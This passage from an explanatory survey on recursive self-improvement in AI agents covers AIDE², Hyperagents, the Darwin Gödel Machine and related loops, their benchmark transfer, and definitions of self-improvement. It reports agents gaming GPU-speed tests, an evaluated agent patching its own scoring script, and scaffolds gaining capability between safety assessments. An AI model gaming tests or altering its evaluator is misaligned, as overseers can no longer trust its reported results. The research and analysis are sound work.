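| Hand-tuned | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both evolved agents beat the initial one on every benchmark, which is strong evidence that the improvement was not specific to the search tasks. Their advantage over the hand-tuned agent is less consistent. Their lead on ALE-Bench is far too large to be due to chance, but the hand-tuned agent was no better than the initial one there, so two years of work on it had apparently not helped with this kind of problem. On FML-Bench, the evolved and hand-tuned agents effectively tied. On MLE-Bench, the step-85 agent's lead is about the size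 of its standard error, although the step-47 agent's lead is clearer. The weather result is large but comes from one task with three runs per agent.

The gains also carried over to stronger models, at least in programming contests. With a larger budget, Gemini 3 Flash in the step-85 scaffold scored 1858 on ALE-Bench, compared with 1796 for Claude Fable 5 in the initial scaffold. On MLE-Bench, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

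### Less score gaming

Srikanth and colleagues then looked for score gaming in a type of task the search had not used. Each agent tried to write faster code for a graphics chip and could see only how fast the code ran in isolation. The researchers then used the code in the training of a real model. They counted it as gamed if it had appeared more than 2% faster in isolation but either crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup.

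The gaming rate fell from 55% for the initial agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85, compared with 39% for the hand-tuned agent. Of the 38 cases, the initial agent gamed 21, the hand-tuned agent 15 and the step-85 agent 12. The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, but the step-85 agent's lead of three cases over the hand-tuned agent could easily be chance. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), an account of Weco's July report, shows the same pattern with somewhat different rates of 63% for the initial agent, 42% for the hand-tuned agent and 34% for the step-85 agent.

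The loop never measured gaming on these tasks, but selecting on private scores may have favored agents whose solutions work beyond the visible test. The final agent also tells the model that hidden data will determine the score and to prefer robust solutions. The researchers did not test which change reduced the gaming. Their measure can also count code as gaming when no trick was intended, since code tuned for one input size can lose its advantage in a real model.

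### The ignition test and Weco's levels

In what they call the ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues put the step-47 agent in the outer role and compared it with the hand-tuned agent that had produced it. Each started from the same inner agent and had three runs of 50 steps. Evaluating versions takes far more resources than writing them, so the two agents used nearly equal resources.

The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved proposer and 0.782 with the hand-tuned one. The evolved proposer got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the hand-tuned one, so it may work faster. The researchers consider the result inconclusive because the runs were few and their grades varied. They say more runs, with full tests of the final agents, would cost too much.

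Weco published its own scale for such results, *4 Levels of Recursive Self-Improvement*, on July 10, 2026, four days before it announced AIDE², according to the website iCompaas. Noqta describes the two levels that matter here:

| Level | What it requires | Weco's claim for AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, "Net Positive" | Repeated improvements that carry over to new tasks and beat a fair human baseline on a fixed budget | Reached |
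| Level 2, "Ignition" | An improved agent that is also a better improver than the one before it | Not reached |

The evidence for Level 1 is fairly good, although it depends on treating Weco's own product as a fair human baseline. Srikanth and colleagues support this choice by showing that the hand-tuned agent scored above six other research agents on FML-Bench, but the leading scores were close together. Reaching Level 1 also doesn't show whether the proposer improved, because a loop whose proposer never changes can reach it, as the eight-day run did.

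### Size, transfer and compounding

The measured benefit of an evolved proposer is largest where the original proposer was weakest:

| System | Original proposer | Measure | Original | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Simple program with a one-sentence instruction | imp@50 in mathematics grading | 0.0 | 0.620 |
| SelfSearch, GPT-5.6 | Basic coding agent with written guidance | SWE-bench Verified | 74.6% | 76.2% |
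| SelfSearch, DeepSeek V4 | Basic coding agent with written guidance | SWE-bench Verified | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| AIDE² | Product developed over two years | Private grade after 50 steps | 0.782 | 0.780 |

The tasks and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, and the Hyperagents figure includes the effect of fixing the output format. Still, the results suggest that loops can give a crude proposer the basic features an engineer would have added, such as memory and a record of scores. We don't know whether loops can improve a proposer that already has these features. Researchers could test this by starting Hyperagents from a strong proposer with correctly formatted output.

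The evidence for transfer is stronger. In the mathematics experiment, five proposers from separate runs all worked in a field they had not seen, and moving the proposer without the task agent preserved the benefit. SelfSearch and AIDE² also produced agents that did better on unfamiliar benchmarks, but those results measure the agents' own work, not their skill as proposers.

Compounding requires more than one successful handover. Suppose the first proposer gains $g$ points with a certain budget, and each new proposer gains $r$ times as much as the one before it with the same budget. If $r$ is less than 1, the total gain can never exceed:

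$$g + gr + gr^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, all later proposers together add only as much as the first one. Gains accelerate only if $r$ stays above 1. The loop can therefore stop making progress even if an evolved proposer is better than the original, because improvements may get harder to find faster than the proposer gets better at finding them.

None of the three studies measures $r$ over several generations. AIDE² tested one handover, and SelfSearch made ten but compared only the final agents. Hyperagents comes closest, with a 200-round search in which the transferred proposers' early lead had shrunk to 3 points by the end. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wen (2026) similarly concludes that some systems have improved the way they produce later updates, but only in limited settings, and that no study has established reliable acceleration.

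## When such a loop counts as self-improvement

Whether these loops count as self-improvement depends on the definition as well as the measurements. Jeff Clune helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose full title describes its agents as self-improving. In July 2026, however, he put the chance of a self-improving AI at only about 10% within two years and 50% within five, according to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026). That forecast concerns mature recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a more capable version of itself, which then builds a better one. Researchers use much the same words for this process, for systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, and for several things in between.

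### Good, Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The machine doesn't have to edit its own code for this to happen, because its successor can be a separate machine with new hardware. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats Good's idea as a feedback process in technology, which can involve AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computing infrastructure.

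Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, does rewrite itself. It begins with an ordinary method for its task and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its surroundings and its goal. The goal takes the form of a utility $U$, a number that measures what the machine achieves over the rest of its life. Alongside its ordinary work, the machine searches for proofs, and it makes a change only after proving that:

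$$E[U \mid \text{rewrite now}] > E[U \mid \text{keep the current code and go on searching}]$$

$E$ is the expected value. The right-hand side includes any better rewrites that the machine might find later, so a change that helps now but blocks a larger improvement would fail the test. The rule covers all the code, including the part that searches for proofs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) is about the speed of such a process. People have improved their knowledge and tools for centuries, but they cannot rewrite the basic design of their brains. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking procedures would use each improvement to look for the next one. Yudkowsky expected this either to run out of improvements quickly or to accelerate sharply, because steady growth would need returns to diminish at just the right rate. The ratio $r$ between the gains of successive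 proposers would have to stay close to 1.

### Replacing proof with test scores

Later systems test their changes because such proofs are generally impractical, as Srikanth and colleagues explain. Nobody can write axioms that would let a system prove how a new prompt will affect a model with billions of weights.

The most obvious loss is certainty. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what happens when every candidate is exactly as good as the original and the scores differ only through independent noise. If the loop accepts each candidate that beats the best score so far, the expected number of acceptances from $N$ candidates is:

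$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{N+1}$$

A loop that accepts every new highest score will accept some candidates even if they are all only as good as the starting agent, because the latest of $i$ noisy scores has a $1/i$ chance of being the highest. With 99 such candidates, it accepts 4.2 on average. AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 rewrites, which noise alone could plausibly produce. Its results on benchmarks outside the search are much better evidence of improvement than the number of accepted changes.

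A proof would also cover the long-term effects of a change, while a benchmark measures only the agent's current work. It can therefore miss the value of a change such as SelfSearch's tool for reading old edit records. Tests also only sample the goal, which leaves room for score gaming.

Requiring proof also has drawbacks. A Gödel machine could prove that a harmful change is useful if its axioms are false, and it would not make a useful change that it couldn't prove useful.

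### Does the agent have to change itself?

Robeyns and colleagues argue that ADAS is not self-improving, because one agent does the tasks and a separate, fixed agent improves it. In their system, SICA, the best agent so far writes the next change. They chose this design because an agent that gets better at coding can use that ability in the next round, and they hope the gains will compound.

This rule also excludes the main run of AIDE², because a fixed agent wrote the rewrites and no improvement in the inner agent could make the next rewrite better. Srikanth and colleagues still call that run recursive self-improvement, because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. Each parent writes the code for its own modification, but a separate model with fixed instructions decides what to modify. *Hyperagents* identifies this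 fixed step as the bottleneck.

The rule concerns who makes the change, so an agent can meet it without getting better at making changes. For example, an optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can process its own code. The new compiler runs faster but applies the same optimizations, so processing the code again produces the same program and the improvement ends. SICA may have become better at making changes, but Chen and colleagues found no comparison of how well its earlier and later versions do this.

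### Do later rounds have to benefit?

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, write that recursive self-improvement aims to turn gains into a stronger capacity for further gains, and stress that repeated optimization alone does not show that this has happened. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and other agents with bodies, also reserves "recursive" for loops that change the improvement process itself, and finds that few systems qualify.

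This position is close to Yudkowsky's, and it allows several programs to share the work. Suppose ADAS wrote a better coding agent, which then became the proposer. Later rounds would benefit, even if one agent still did the tasks and another wrote the changes.

The difficulty is in showing the benefit. Let $g(s, I)$ be the gain that improver $I$ can be expected to make from starting agent $s$ with a certain budget. A later improver $I_2$ is better than an earlier one, $I_1$, at this starting point if:

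$$g(s, I_2) > g(s, I_1)$$

An ordinary run measures $g(s_1, I_1)$ and later $g(s_2, I_2)$, after both the agent and the improver have changed, so it never measures both sides. Chen and colleagues give the example of two agents that both score zero. Any improver can raise the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.8. If a loop works on the first agent early and the second later, its improver appears to have become eight times as good, although it has not improved. Something similar could happen when an agent scores zero because of its output format. An early change may almost fix the format without raising the score, which leaves an easy gain for the next proposer.

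Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only four start an earlier and a later improver from identical agents with matched budgets. Those four include STOP and MetaRSI. In MetaRSI, the updated improver gained 7.2 points and the original gained 4.9. A language model did much of the survey's classification and made many mistakes in a sample that people checked, but a human coder independently assessed the improver comparisons.

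Chen and colleagues do not count the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents*, because it transferred the task agent together with the proposer. The November version of *Hyperagents*, which appeared after their October search, also tests the proposer alone, which largely answers this objection.

### Do fixed weights rule it out?

A stricter view is that no loop around a fixed model can be full recursive self-improvement. Zelikman and colleagues said this about STOP. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, say the same of the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because its language model stays fixed and partly because people wrote its benchmarks and selection rules. There is some support for this view, since the model supplies most of an agent's ability, and in the SIA experiments weight updates sped up graphics code far more than scaffold changes had.

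But a system can change its weights without changing how it improves. *Hyperagents* mentions programs that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by training against themselves. Their weights changed constantly, but the learning algorithm stayed as people had designed it. A scaffold can also change so much that the weights no longer matter. One scaffold that Meta-Harness wrote for ALFWorld solved every search task without calling the language model.

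*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes a criterion that does not depend on weights. Self-revision levels off if the set of changes the agent can reach stays the same, and it can keep accelerating only if that set keeps growing. A new tool might enlarge the set, so the loop would not necessarily level off just because the model is fixed. This is still a hypothesis, and the proposed test would hold the model fixed and vary only the scaffold.

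The choice of definition matters in practice because, according to the same paper, current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training. An agent whose scaffold changes between assessments may therefore become more capable without anyone checking.

### A narrower name

Li and colleagues prefer the term "recursive self-design", which does not require any change to the weights. They set four requirements:

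1. The target is an AI system with parts that can be inspected and edited, such as its tools, prompts or code.
2. An AI-driven process proposes the changes.
3. Results on an external task influence which changes survive.
4. Later rounds can start from the surviving versions.

They also distinguish redesign from ordinary tuning. Changing the number of retries is weak evidence of redesign. Adding a new editing tool or a new way of summarizing long conversations is stronger, because it changes how the agent works. In their assessment, the Darwin Gödel Machine fully meets all four requirements, and STOP meets some of them only partly. ShinkaEvolve falls further short because it mainly edits programs that solve a problem, rather than the system that does the improving.

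The narrower name suits the evidence because it implies less, but ADAS shows a gap in the definition. In ADAS, an AI writes the agents, tests score them, and later rounds build on the archive, so it appears to meet all four requirements as written. Li and colleagues nevertheless treat it only as related evidence. They explain that the Darwin Gödel Machine meets a stronger requirement, that the new agents must themselves be able to make later modifications. This requirement would justify the word "self", but it is missing from their list.

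*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) keeps the older term "recursive self-improvement" but limits the claim. It notes that researchers now use the term for loops around frozen models, and adopts this weaker sense for its own system. It calls a gain self-improvement only if a control lineage provides a baseline for measuring it.

### Five conditions, applied to six systems

Much of the disagreement disappears when each requirement becomes a separate condition:

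1. Changes persist and affect later tasks.
2. The proposer is among the things that the loop changes.
3. The proposer measurably improves, so that it gains more than an earlier proposer would from the same starting agent.
4. The gain on the tasks survives equal budgets and unseen tasks.
5. Gains compound over several generations of proposers.

| System | Changes persist | Proposer changes | Proposer improves | Gain survives equal budgets and unseen tasks | Gains compound |
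|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$k$ sampling | No | No | No | Not applicable, since it changes no agent | No |
| AlphaEvolve | In the programs it writes | Only its instructions | Slight evidence | Partly tested | Not shown |
| ADAS | Yes | No | No | Unseen tasks yes, equal budgets not tested | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | In part | Suggestive evidence | Mostly unseen tasks yes, equal budgets not tested | Not shown |
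| Hyperagents | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a very basic start | Unseen tasks yes, equal rounds but not equal costs | Not shown |
| AIDE² | Yes | Not in the main run | Inconclusive | Yes | Not shown |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. AlphaEvolve can evolve the instructions it gives its models, and it did worse on a test problem without this feature, but the rest of its search procedure stays fixed. In ADAS, the proposer reads an archive that grows each round. The table treats this archive as information for the proposer, not as part of it, because otherwise almost any search that keeps a record of past attempts would count as changing its proposer.

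A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting others. Chen and colleagues point out that a better final agent, steady progress within a run and a better improver are distinct claims that each need their own evidence. AIDE² has the strongest evidence that its gain carries over to new tasks, but its proposer did not change in the main run. Hyperagents has better evidence of an improved proposer, but less control over costs.

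The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents can fairly be called self-improving, because their agents help write their own successors and do better on new tasks. In ADAS and the main run of AIDE², one agent automatically improves another. Of these six systems, only Hyperagents has good evidence for recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, though its original proposer was very weak.

### What people still supply

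People supplied essential parts of every system in the table. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Li and colleagues list the initial agent and its tools, the benchmarks, the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, and the isolated test environment. People also paid for the run, and an AI company had trained the model.

This alone can't disqualify a loop, because it would disqualify the classic examples too. People would have to write the Gödel machine's axioms and utility function and build Good's first ultraintelligent machine. It matters more whether the loop needs new human work in every round. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop in which people made about two repairs to the scaffold for every skill change the loop accepted. Over 123 rounds, the robot never completed its target task. Even if it had, much of the credit would have belonged to the people making the repairs. AIDE²,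 by contrast, ran autonomously for eight days.

A larger limitation is that people set the goals. Zitong Yang, whose Stanford doctoral dissertation was about self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. In scaffold loops, the proposer can choose individual changes, but people choose the benchmark and therefore the kind of ability the loop rewards. Yang considers verification the real gap. If an AI cannot tell whether its new version is better, the loop may stop after one round.

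The most difficult question is whether the loop must also change its evaluator, as some definitions require. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, reserve the term "open-ended" for systems that also modify the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external standard. They found that nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed study bounded improvement, in which a system is improved against a fixed outside evaluator.

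The Red Queen Gödel Machine is a hard case for this distinction. It replaces its evaluators as it runs, but checks each replacement against a fixed set of graded examples. This outside standard limits the loop's autonomy and also provides the main evidence that the loop has improved anything. Without it, the loop would be more open-ended, but nobody could tell whether rising scores meant better work.

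AIDE² is a case where this boundary is unclear. The scoring script for one task crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent's code included a patch for this fault. Srikanth and colleagues stress that the system repaired the evaluation rather than exploiting it, while Chen and colleagues classify the same event as a compromised audit. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the fault was real but an agent under evaluation had changed how the evaluation worked. The patch may therefore account for part of the rise in the agent's grade. The four outside benchmarks did not use this script.

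The budget and the model are easier to account for. A larger budget lets a loop run longer, and a better model improves the agent without the loop. Neither rules out self-improvement if researchers hold both constant when they measure the gain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends specifying where and how much people are involved, instead of requiring complete independence.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

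AlphaEvolve's effect on its own model family is a borderline case. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and one of its programs shortened a Gemini training run by 1%. Robeyns and colleagues note that such results may speed up the training of the model behind the system. The change persists and can affect a model that later proposes changes, so it fits Good's idea of machines that help design better machines. However, the agent did not improve its own scaffold, because engineers put the program into use and trained the new model.

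The effect is also small. If each of ten model generations shortened training by another 1%, the remaining training time would be:

$$0.99^{10} = 0.904$$

That is a total saving of less than 10%. Faster training also doesn't make the next model a better proposer unless the developer uses the saved time to train it further or to try more ideas. Testing whether the next model is better would require running AlphaEvolve on the same problems with two models, only one of which had benefited from the saving.

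### The wider acceleration of AI research

A much larger feedback process is under way inside AI companies. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

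This process differs from a scaffold loop because the company trains new models. Weights, training data, methods and scaffolds can all change, and people do part of the work. According to Chen, Wang and Qu, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, but choosing research directions remained a bottleneck.

METR's estimate therefore doesn't show what a loop can achieve around a fixed model. The inconclusive test of AIDE²'s improved proposer also isn't evidence against that estimate, because new models can speed up research even if no scaffold loop ever produces a better proposer.

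The estimate is closer to evidence of compounding than anything in the table, because it suggests that earlier progress in AI is speeding up later progress. But one doubling of speed does not show that the process will sustain itself, which would require the faster progress to cause a further increase in speed, beyond what more staff and computing power would have produced.
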